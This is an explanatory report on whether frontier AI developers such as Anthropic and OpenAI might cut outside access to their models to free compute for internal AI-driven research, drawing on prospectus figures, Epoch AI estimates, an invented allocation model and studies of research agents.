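# Frontier AI developers withdrawing outside access to their models to free compute for internal AI research

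## What it means to withdraw access, and why a developer might

A frontier developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Training a model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and so does running the finished model to answer users' questions. Serving compute is the computing power that runs models for outside users, paying or not. Research compute is the computing power that goes into experiments, training and the developer's own use of models in research. Because chips are scarce, a developer that puts more of them into research usually has fewer left to serve outside users.

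AI systems now do a good deal of AI research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. A model that is good at research is valuable to its developer even if nobody else pays to use it, and the chips that serve customers could instead run the developer's own research agents. A developer that came to value in-house work above sales might release its best models late, ration access to them, or keep them to itself. Forecasters, policy analysts and governments, who use the same models as the public, would then have to work with weaker models than the developer's staff.

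Companies also hold models back for reasons that have nothing to do with chips, and from the outside the cases look much alike.

### How developers sell access

Businesses mostly buy access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request to the machines that run the model and receives an answer, and the developer charges by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. Individuals more often pay a monthly subscription for an app, with a cap on use. Cloud companies also resell models. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, sells Anthropic's Claude to its own business customers through its Bedrock platform (Fortune, 2026).

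In all these arrangements, the customer never holds a copy of the model. The developer or its cloud partner runs it and can stop doing so. The developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, publishes the parameters, so anyone with suitable machines can run the model and the developer cannot later take it back.

How much revenue a developer loses by restricting access depends on how its customers pay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports from the company's pre-listing prospectus that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers on usage-based fees. A developer loses a sale each time it refuses a request from a customer who pays by usage. Subscribers pay the same fee whether or not they reach their usage cap, so a developer can lower the cap without losing revenue until subscribers start to cancel.

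Developers rent most of their chips from other companies. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its investors, customers and rivals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". Outside users could therefore lose access because a cloud company wanted its chips for itself, even if the developer never chose research over sales.

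### Between training and release

Before releasing a newly trained model as a product, the developer tests what it can do and what harm it might do, trains it to refuse certain requests, adds filters, often makes smaller and cheaper versions, and finds the machines to serve it. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further refinement before it released GPT-4 (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*).

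Staff start using a model before all this is finished. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) collects some of the companies' own statements about this. Anthropic's employees used its Mythos Preview model widely in the later stages of its development, after a 24-hour window for stress-testing its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend). OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run that produced new versions of Codex. Staff may also use different versions from those customers later get. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request and stay inside the company.

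Training also no longer ends on a clear date. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips* that Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data-centre team, told an audience that the company's models are essentially in constant training. It makes more sense to measure from a model's first use inside the company. The access lag is the time from that first use until a given outside group can use the model. It varies by group, since a government tester or a chosen business partner may have a model well before the public does.

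### One pool of chips

In a May 2026 podcast interview, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, described how the company divides its chips. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* includes the full interview. Anthropic runs chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and uses all three "fungibly" to develop models, support its employees' own work and serve customers. The episode notes to Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026) mention daily meetings to allocate the chips.

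Training a model and serving it to customers overlap. In reinforcement learning, which is a large part of modern training, the model attempts a task many times and the developer strengthens whatever scored well. Each attempt is an ordinary run of the model, like those that serve customers. Rao called the process "basically inference within a sandbox with a reward function", where inference means running a model. A developer can use the same chip to answer customers in the morning and run practice attempts in the afternoon.

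Developers have limited freedom to move compute between customers and research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., 2026) notes that pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of text, requires months of planning and hardware reserved for it. A developer cannot start and stop it to suit the day's traffic. But Rao said that Anthropic can adjust its allocations "on a relatively short time horizon", and that it will not let compute for model development fall below a certain level, even if serving customers gets harder. Employees' use of the models takes up additional chips that could otherwise bring in "billions of dollars of revenue".

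Rao had an incentive to impress investors, so the claim that Anthropic uses compute more efficiently than any rival should be treated with some skepticism. The interchangeability is harder to doubt, because the prospectus describes the same software for assigning work across chips and clouds. OpenAI seems to face the same choice. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Kim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company's "most intense internal conversations" are about how to allocate compute.

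### What counts as internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use nearly the same wording, but add that the system must be in working use, not still in development.

Charnock and colleagues object to the word "exclusively". They define an internally deployed model as any model that does privileged tasks in the company, whether or not customers can also buy it. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the company's research, development or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models. They propose a separate term, "unreleased models", for models available only or almost only to the developer.

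Both sides have a point because they worry about different things. Stix and colleagues are concerned with systems that nobody outside the company has examined. Charnock and colleagues focus on how much autonomy a model has inside the company and who checks its work, because even a publicly available model can damage a training pipeline. They also acknowledge that unreleased models carry their own dangers, since outsiders can hardly judge what such a model could do if stolen.

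Part of the disagreement is over whether to define a system or a model. Stix and colleagues define a system, which includes the model, its prompts and any connected databases. If a developer connects a publicly sold model to private code, the result may therefore be a system that only the developer has. This is probably why Kwon and Casper can open with the example of how Anthropic might connect Claude Code, a coding tool anyone can buy, to its own private code. Charnock and colleagues define a model, and on a strict reading the word "exclusively" in their definition would rule out that example.

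For questions about access and compute, internal deployment is better defined broadly, as a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not outsiders can use it too. Staff take up chips when they use a released model, just as they do when they use an unreleased one, meaning a trained model that the general public and ordinary customers cannot use. A developer could therefore move half its serving chips to in-house agents without having any unreleased models. An unreleased model that sits idle in storage, meanwhile, uses no chips.

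### Four motives for withholding

A developer that is short of chips may withdraw outside access to free them for research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core of its business plan. A company with that plan has a reason to give compute to its research agents before its customers.

A developer might also withdraw access to keep its model from rivals. A competitor that can buy access to a strong model can use it to speed up its own research and can copy it by distillation, which means collecting the model's answers and training a cheaper model on them.

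A developer may also want to give its own products an advantage. If it sells a coding assistant, it could use its newest model there and offer only the previous one to competing assistants, which buy access through the API.

A developer may also withhold a model for safety. For example, it may limit a model that is very good at finding software flaws to internal use until it has filters that stop customers from using the model to break into computer systems.

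Governments can also delay a release, for reasons that are not the developer's own. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026 on the gap between insiders' and outsiders' access, attributes much of the expected growth in delays to government involvement.

The main evidence on how much weight AI researchers give these motives comes from interviews with 25 of them in August and September 2025. Field and colleagues asked whether companies would publicly release models that could substantially speed up AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on factors such as company culture or government intervention. Competitive advantage came up as a reason for secrecy in 12 transcripts, limited compute in 10, and worry about capabilities spreading in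 six. The sample was small and not random (182 researchers were invited), so the proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole. The interviews do show that the compute motive was already familiar in 2025 to people inside and outside the companies.

The motives also overlap in the interviews. One participant, a PhD student, expected companies to keep their largest models unreleased "not only because it's uneconomical but also because it risks distillation", which combines a cost motive with a secrecy motive. The category for spreading capabilities also mixes motives, since it covers both the fear of copying and the fear that outsiders will misuse the technology.

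### Three tests

To tell a withdrawal for the sake of compute from the other kinds, one has to answer three questions.

1. Did outsiders lose access, or did the access lag grow?
2. Did compute move from serving to research?
3. Did the move of compute cause the loss of access?

A developer can reduce outside access without ending it. *Model access for third-parties* lists several limits besides non-release and delay: safeguards that apply to outsiders but not staff, prices, rate limits, and a lack of tools for adapting a model to one's own work. It also matters who still has access. A reply under the post does not count a bespoke deal with a drug company as wide deployment, and proposes checking whether PauseAI UK, a campaign group that wants AI development paused, could use the model.

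A fall in the share of compute that serves customers is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't by itself show that a developer is withdrawing access, because developers keep adding chips. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 40 for customers and the rest for research. A year later it has 200 units and uses 60 for customers. The compute serving customers has grown by half, but its share has fallen from 40% to 30%. If customers wanted only 60 units, the company met all of their demand. If they wanted 80, it left a quarter of the demand unmet while its research compute more than doubled. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing the compute used for in-house inference with the compute used for outside users, because a company that is merely growing would tend to increase both.

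Holding back a new model avoids an increase in serving compute, but does not by itself free any compute already in use. Serving compute is the number of requests multiplied by the compute each one takes. Suppose a developer answers a million requests a day on its old model, at one unit of compute each, and has just finished a new model that needs three. If it keeps the new model internal, it still uses a million units a day to serve the old one. It avoids the two million extra units a day that a release would have needed if every customer had switched. That saving may be the whole reason for the delay, but it counts as shifting compute to research only if the chips that the release would have used go to research instead.

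Keeping a new model inside can even use more compute than releasing it. Rao said that each recent Claude generation processed tokens more efficiently than the last. If the new model needs half a unit per request, withholding it uses an extra half a million units a day, though a better model would also draw more requests. To free chips that are already serving customers, a developer has to answer fewer requests or use less compute on each, through caps, higher prices, queues or smaller models. The PhD student in the interviews expected companies to distil the big unreleased model into cheaper ones and sell those. Any chips freed that way would come from using the cheaper models, and customers would still get answers.

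The cause of a restriction is the hardest part to establish, because a company rarely has only one reason for a decision and has little incentive to publish an unflattering one. How the restriction ends may be better evidence than the developer's explanation. If the developer was short of chips, access should loosen when new data centres open. If it was holding a model back for safety, the restriction should end when the safeguards are ready, even if chips are still scarce. If it was guarding a secret, it has much less to protect once a rival sells something as good.

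## Where developers' compute goes now

Outsiders have usable figures on how OpenAI divided its compute between research and customers in 2024 and 2025, and on how Anthropic did so in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's figures come from investor documents and press reports, and Anthropic's from its October 2026 prospectus. For Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit, outsiders are still mostly estimating how many chips each developer has.

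### OpenAI's shift towards customers

In 2024 OpenAI spent nearly three dollars on research and development (R&D) compute for every dollar it spent on serving its models, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power. Epoch based this on documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving (inference) and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" for accounting purposes. Epoch assumed two years, which would put research compute spending in 2024 at about $2 billion. Adding the training cost gives $5 billion for R&D, or 74% of total compute spending.

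The R&D share doesn't depend much on the two-year guess. It rises to 77% if OpenAI spread the cost over three years and falls to 69% if OpenAI didn't spread it at all. A bigger weakness is that when the documents were written, the figures for the last quarter of 2024 were still projections.

OpenAI spent most of the $5 billion on experiments and much less on the final training runs of the models it released. Epoch AI's upper estimates for GPT-4.5's final run are 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 165 days and $3 per chip-hour, which together give a cost of about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the R&D compute bill. AI research agents would take over the experiments, so a developer that automates its research already has a large compute budget to give them before it takes any chips away from serving customers. It is unclear whether other companies spend their R&D compute the same way. Epoch AI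 made the same comparison for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, using their stock-market filings. It expected companies that can learn from the leaders to need fewer experiments, and found that MiniMax fitted this pattern but Z.ai did not.

By 2025 OpenAI's compute spending had become roughly evenly split between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which again relies on reported figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's cloud compute bill grew from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. Spending on research therefore rose from $5 billion to about $8 billion, while spending on serving customers rose from $1.8 billion to about $8 billion and accounted for roughly two-thirds of the total increase.

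If OpenAI had badly wanted to move compute from customers to research, it would hardly have let serving compute more than quadruple. But this is only one year's change, and AI did less of the research in 2025 than it does now, so it doesn't rule out a later reversal.

These figures may understate the share of compute used for serving, because they probably leave out the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI estimates that those chips were equal to up to about 25% of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Adding that upper estimate to the 2025 figures raises the serving share from half to about 60%. However, OpenAI may not have been able to move those chips to research, because a developer doesn't necessarily control the machines on which a cloud partner resells its models.

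For 2026, Epoch reports only a total for OpenAI, a planned compute budget of about $50 billion.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's split in early 2026 looks more like OpenAI's in 2024. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports from the prospectus that compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Revenue rose from $1.163 billion to $16.286 billion over the same period.

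Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of Anthropic's $8.945 billion compute bill went to R&D, and estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. By that estimate, serving cost less than $2.98 billion and everything else cost at least $5.96 billion.

The serving figure is an estimate, and an exact figure would be hard to produce because customers, staff and training share the same chips. Someone has to choose how to divide the cost among them. For example, a chip kept idle in case customer traffic rises could count as serving compute or as spare research capacity.

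OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its compute money on R&D in 2024, when AI agents did far less of the work than they do now. Companies racing to build better models tend to spend this way when they don't yet have much revenue, whether or not AI is doing the research. A large research share is therefore not evidence that AI agents are crowding out customers.

A change in Anthropic's split would be more informative, and there is slight evidence of one. Epoch AI estimates that Claude use resold by cloud companies took roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025 and brought in 20–25% of its revenue from running models. If compute was proportional to that revenue, all serving took around 40–50% of Anthropic's compute that year. A fall to less than a third would be a shift towards research, the opposite of OpenAI's shift.

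That evidence is too weak to show a trend, because it combines several rounded numbers and resold use may need more or less compute per dollar than direct use. Serving may also have grown in absolute terms. On the same rough assumptions, Anthropic spent around $1.5 billion on it per half-year in 2025 and up to $2.98 billion in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic and OpenAI also account for resold models differently. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Claude, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue, pays for the compute, and records the cloud company's cut as a separate expense. If the customer had instead bought an OpenAI model from Microsoft before 2026, OpenAI would have recorded $20 of revenue and no compute cost. The same kind of sale therefore adds to Anthropic's serving compute but not to OpenAI's. Epoch thinks the choice of method could change its estimates of the two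 companies' total compute by 10–25%.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

The other three large American developers belong to companies that have many other uses for chips. Epoch measures their computing power in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of operations per second. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 996,000 for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. OpenAI had about 1.74 million and Anthropic 1.19 million.

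Google's finance chief has said that about half of the parent company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025, with a similar split to follow in 2026. The cloud half includes chips that Google rents to other companies, including Anthropic, and most business use of Google's Gemini models. The other half covers DeepMind's research, but also the consumer Gemini app, AI answers in Google Search, and advertising, so the split does not separate research from serving.

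DeepMind's research share can be estimated indirectly in two ways. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported $16.76 billion of expenses in 2025 under a heading that mostly covers shared AI research. Epoch AI compares this with OpenAI's R&D spending and infers that DeepMind used roughly a million H100-equivalents for R&D at the end of the year, which would be about 63% of Epoch's central estimate of DeepMind's compute. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, has estimated that DeepMind's training took roughly 40% of all Google's compute. Applying that share to Epoch's figure for Google's working chips gives about 1.37 million H100-equivalents, or 87% of the same central estimate.

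Both methods suggest that DeepMind uses more compute for research than for serving. But Epoch's estimate of DeepMind's total ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so the percentages are not very reliable and could not be used to detect a ten-point shift from one year to the next.

At Meta, AI research competes for chips mainly with the software that chooses posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users. Epoch guesses that Meta's Superintelligence Labs get about half of the company's working chips, with a plausible range from a third to four-fifths, and calls the estimate "pretty rough". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has promised the labs "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Meta could keep that promise by taking chips from ad ranking, without affecting the people who use its AI models.

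SpaceX now rents some of SpaceXAI's computing capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. A developer with spare chips can therefore earn money from them without serving its own models to anyone. Some of a company's research compute may also be in a rival's data centre.

### Dollars, watts and chips

Most of the splits above are of spending. Developers pay very different prices for computing power, so a share of spending is a poor guide to a share of computing power. Epoch's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic show how much the two measures can differ.

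| Measure | OpenAI's growth, 2024 to 2025 | Anthropic relative to OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud compute spending over the year | 2.4 times | 42% |
| Electrical power at year-end | 3.2 times | about 74% |
| H100-equivalents at year-end | 4.5 times | 68% |

Timing explains part of the gap. Spending covers a whole year, while power and chips are counted on the last day, so a company that adds most of its chips in December looks smaller by spending than by power or chips. Newer chips also do more work per watt and per dollar. Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's own chips, which may be cheaper than Nvidia's. Anthropic's power figure needs extra caution because it comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had reason to make its rival look small.

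Prices can also distort the split within a single company. Suppose a developer rents 70 chips for research on long contracts at $1 each, then rents 30 more at short notice for $1.50 each to handle a rush of customers. Serving uses 30% of the chips but accounts for 39% of the spending. If the developer later replaces the expensive rentals with chips at $1 each, serving falls to 30% of spending, even though it still uses 30 chips.

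Price differences make Anthropic's compute spending hard to compare over time. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's amended prospectus, filed on 2 November 2026, gives $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments as one of the two main causes of its third-quarter operating loss. This compute cost "significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year contracts. It made up about half of the quarter's compute bill. Anyone who compares the first half of 2026 with the second will have to work out how much of the change came from prices, and which uses got the more expensive compute.

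### Inside the research share

The part of research compute that matters most here is what goes to AI research agents and the experiments they run.

Anthropic's snapshot of its compute use for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 put AI-driven research at about 12% and safety work at about 6%. The company's compute bill averaged about $760 million a week in the third quarter. If the 12% is a share of all compute, AI-driven research cost about $90 million that week. If it is a share of research compute only, and research took two-thirds of the total, AI-driven research cost about $60 million. Safety work would cost half as much in either case.

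Either way, AI-driven research was probably using less compute than customers were. If serving customers still took nearly a third of total compute in July, cutting them all off and giving their chips to AI-driven research would have multiplied that research's compute by about four or five. But Anthropic could get part of that increase without losing revenue by taking chips from other research.

One week of data can't show a trend, particularly at a company that reallocates its chips every day. Agents would have a smaller share of compute during a large pre-training run than in a quiet week after it, even if they did exactly the same amount of work. It also isn't obvious whether compute counts as AI-driven or ordinary research when a researcher picks the question and an agent writes the code and runs the experiment. Two companies could classify the same work differently and report very different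 shares.

The prospectus does show a trend in Anthropic's in-house use of Claude. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, reports that the value of this use at list prices grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, equivalent to doubling every month. In April, the monthly value exceeded the company's monthly personnel expense, excluding pay in shares, for the first time.

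As Neely points out, this is a notional value, because Anthropic doesn't pay itself retail prices for its own model. A 250-fold rise in value also doesn't mean a 250-fold rise in chips. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, lists prices per million output tokens of $10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $50 for the more capable Fable 5.1. If staff switched from Sonnet to Fable and generated the same number of tokens, the value of their use would rise fivefold, but the compute might rise by more or less, depending on how much each model uses per token. An unreleased model has no list price, so the company would have to make one up.

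Even so, changes in the mix of models can't easily explain a 250-fold rise, and in-house use clearly grew sharply. The multiple doesn't show how many chips that use required, since 250 times a tiny amount can still be small. It also covers in-house use in general, including work other than AI research, such as an accountant asking Claude to check a spreadsheet.

OpenAI has reported that its median researcher uses more than $600 worth of agents a day at API prices, and that its researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000 worth. The average must therefore be above $940 a day, because the top tenth of researchers contribute at least $700 to it and the next four-tenths at least $240. It could be far higher if a few people run very large numbers of agents.

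At that minimum, a thousand researchers working 250 days a year would use $235 million worth of agents. This is less than half a percent of OpenAI's planned compute budget for 2026, and the agents presumably cost less to run than the API price. This suggests that the tokens agents use are a small part of OpenAI's compute spending. But an agent can write a few thousand tokens of code and then launch an experiment that occupies hundreds of chips for a week, and the API price doesn't include the experiment. If automated research does start to take compute away from customers, these experiments may well be the main reason.

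Heavy use does not prove that research is progressing quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't measure how much research is speeding up either, and that direct evidence has to come from inside the companies. In the amended prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

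### What a dollar of serving compute earns

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid at least $5.46 for every dollar the company spent on compute to serve them, based on revenue of $16.286 billion and serving compute of at most $2.98 billion. The equivalent figure for OpenAI in 2024 was about $2, based on about $3.7 billion of revenue and $1.8 billion of inference spending. The comparison is rough because the two companies treat resold models differently.

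Anthropic's average revenue of $5.46 per dollar of serving compute doesn't measure what it loses by moving a dollar of compute from customers to research. That average attributes all revenue to serving compute, but customers also pay for the research that made the model good. Revenue was only $1.82 per dollar of total compute spending. Cloud companies that resell Claude also take a cut, which was about 8% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Subtracting it lowers the $5.46 to about $5.

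An additional chip can earn much less than the average chip. Suppose a developer takes in $545 serving customers on 100 chips that cost $1 each, then rents ten more at short notice for $1.50 each.

- If customers are already queuing to pay the full price, the new chips bring in $54.50 for $15, or about $3.63 per dollar.
- If the only people waiting are subscribers who have hit their usage caps, the new chips bring in nothing straight away, because subscribers pay a flat fee.
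- If the developer has to cut all its prices by 10% to find enough buyers, total revenue falls to about $540, which is less than it had before it rented the chips.

Anthropic's recent results suggest that its average revenue per dollar of compute does differ from the revenue that comes with each extra dollar. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion. Sacra calculates that revenue was 2.08 times compute and infrastructure expense in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. Those ratios imply that revenue rose by about $3.15 for each extra dollar of compute spending between the first and second quarters, but by only about $1.25 between the second and third.

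These figures still don't measure the return on compute used to serve customers. The extra spending includes research that may pay off in later quarters, and expensive short-term rentals raised the total. Anthropic also estimates that price cuts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without those cuts, the last figure would have been about $1.40, assuming customers had bought just as much at the old prices. Calculating what one more chip for customers was worth would require a breakdown of the extra compute by use and of the unmet demand.

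## When compute is worth more in research than in sales

The marginal value of compute is what a developer would gain by adding one more unit to a given use, or lose by taking one away. It is usually lower than the average value, because a sensible company starts with its best-paying customers and its most promising experiments.

Suppose the chip that earns the least from customers brings in $4 a day and would be worth $6 a day in research. Moving it to research gains the developer $2 a day. Each further move gains less, because it takes compute from customers who pay more and adds experiments that are less promising. The developer does best by moving chips until another move would gain nothing. If even the chip serving the best-paying customer would be worth more in research, the developer does best by selling nothing.

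A developer can count its revenue from sales each month, but the benefit of research comes later, through better models, and managers have to guess how large it will be. They might therefore take chips from customers because they expect a lot from automated research, even if they turn out to be wrong.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has 100 units of compute. The s-th unit it sells earns 10 − 0.08s, so the first earns almost 10 and the hundredth would earn 2. The r-th unit it gives to research is worth k/r, where k measures how productive research is, so every doubling of research compute adds the same value.

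If k is 300, the developer sells 50 units. The fiftieth unit sold earns 10 − 4 = 6, and the fiftieth unit of research is worth 300/50 = 6, so the developer gains nothing by moving compute either way.

If automation doubles k to 600, the fiftieth unit of compute used for research is worth 12, twice what the fiftieth unit sold earns. The developer moves compute to research until it sells only 25 units, where the last unit in each use is worth 8. Revenue falls by 175, from 400 to 225, but the additional research is worth about 243, a net gain of about 68. The developer stops selling entirely only when k reaches 1,000, because the hundredth unit used for research is then worth 10, as much as the highest-paying customer pays for a unit.

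The picture changes if the developer also gets more chips.

| Total compute | k | Units sold | Share sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 50 | 50% | 400 |
| 100 | 600 | 25 | 25% | 225 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 200 | 300 | about 91 | 45% | about 578 |
| 200 | 600 | about 68 | 34% | about 496 |

If capacity and k both double, the share sold falls from 50% to 34%, but customers get 68 units instead of 50. A falling share therefore doesn't prove that a developer is withdrawing access. Part of the fall comes from the added capacity rather than from automation, since doubling capacity alone lowers the share to 45%.

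Customers can also lose compute to automated research while sales are rising. Without the rise in k, the developer with 200 units would have sold 91 of them. It sold 68, so automated research took 23 units that customers would otherwise have had. An outsider who saw sales grow from 50 to 68 couldn't detect this loss.

Doubling capacity also doubles the level of k at which sales stop, from 1,000 to 2,000. A developer that is adding chips quickly needs a much bigger jump in research productivity before it would turn every customer away.

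### What raises the value of a research chip

Research needs labour, whether human or AI, to come up with ideas and write code, and compute to test the ideas. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a shortage of either limits how useful the other is. He describes this with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45.

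If agents multiply the labour, there are more ideas worth testing on each chip. The formula implies that ten times the labour makes an extra chip about three and a half times as valuable, and that returns diminish more slowly than in the invented example. With Greenblatt's exponent and the same even split of 100 units, doubling the value of research would cut the compute left for sales to about 14 units, rather than 25.

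The best public evidence on how much labour agents add comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team considered most informative, so outsiders can check only the weaker evidence.

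Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much labour the doubling would require. Progress also comes from bigger training runs, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace by themselves. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, that takes four to nine times the labour. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

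With Cotra's equal weighting, ten times the labour would make an extra chip about 3.2 times as valuable, before allowing for improvements getting harder to find. In the invented example with 100 units, that would cut sales from 50 units to about three. Anthropic made no such cut, and its revenue for the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. The simple version of the example doesn't allow for Anthropic having many more chips by then, or for customers wanting far more from the models. Some of the extra labour also went into overcoming the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

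Tadepalli draws a different conclusion from the same formula. If a developer can get more chips at a constant price, its best response to an increase in AI labour is to increase research compute by the same factor. Part of the faster progress is then due to the added compute. Labour's share of the exponents is 55%, so AI's contribution to the acceleration would fall from METR's 80% to about 44%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but compute used for experiments is a separate quantity.

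The assumption of a constant price is the weak point. A developer that cannot buy chips quickly has to take them from other uses, and each additional chip it takes from customers means giving up a more valuable sale. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that Tadepalli concedes this, and that AI would earn the full 80% only if the cost of an extra unit of compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling.

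Research can also be worth more now than later because its gains compound. If a week's experiments cut the compute needed for all later experiments by 10%, the developer benefits for years. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings in much the same way (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors). Managers who believed this would put an enormous value on a research chip today. But many of the same discoveries also reduce the compute needed to serve customers. An improvement that lets the same chips answer 10% more requests is much like adding 10% more serving chips, and some of the benefit reaches outsiders.

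A race with other developers also raises the value of using compute for research. If a rival will make a discovery in three months, making it in one may be worth a great deal, but making it in four is worth little. A developer may therefore give up some of this month's sales to make discoveries sooner, although its rivals are ready to serve any customers it turns away.

### How well agents do research

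Whether giving agents more compute produces better models depends on how well the agents use it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the most detailed test of this, separated the choice of experiments from the coding. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Each attempt had 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The eight tasks included choosing training data, training small language models and making models resist hostile prompts. At least two human experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and the same amount of compute.

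The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute as the best expert to reach the same score, a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier for leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores, regardless of compute used, doubled about every 14.6 months.

A model's better judgement doesn't necessarily make an extra research chip more valuable, so a developer with such a model shouldn't necessarily give research more chips. In the invented example, every doubling of research compute adds the same value. An agent that gets twice as much out of each chip has the same effect as one doubling, and the value of the next chip is unchanged. In Greenblatt's formula, by contrast, a multiplier of 2.3 would make an extra chip about 45% more valuable. A developer that only wanted to reach a fixed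 goal could do it with fewer chips and sell the rest.

The agents' own running costs may matter more. Jaffe and Sherburn set up Claude Opus 5.0 to keep thinking between experiments. It became 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute, at 53% more total cost, though the confidence interval includes no improvement. If the gain is real, a developer that is short of chips for experiments can partly compensate with more in-house inference, which also needs chips but not necessarily the same ones.

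An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run, including the expert's pay. The 40 chip-hours cost $100 at the study's price of $2.50 an hour, so most of the agent's cost was for running models. That split would probably be different for experiments on hundreds of chips.

These tasks suited the agents because each came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. They also had a model classify 540 of the submitted solutions by originality. Most were standard recipes or combinations of known parts, and none contained a newly invented component. None of the human experts' solutions did either, so the result partly reflects what people can do in 40 chip-hours.

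*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models were each given 3,000 chip-hours to invent a new technique for the later stages of training. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its own method slowed training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not improve performance.

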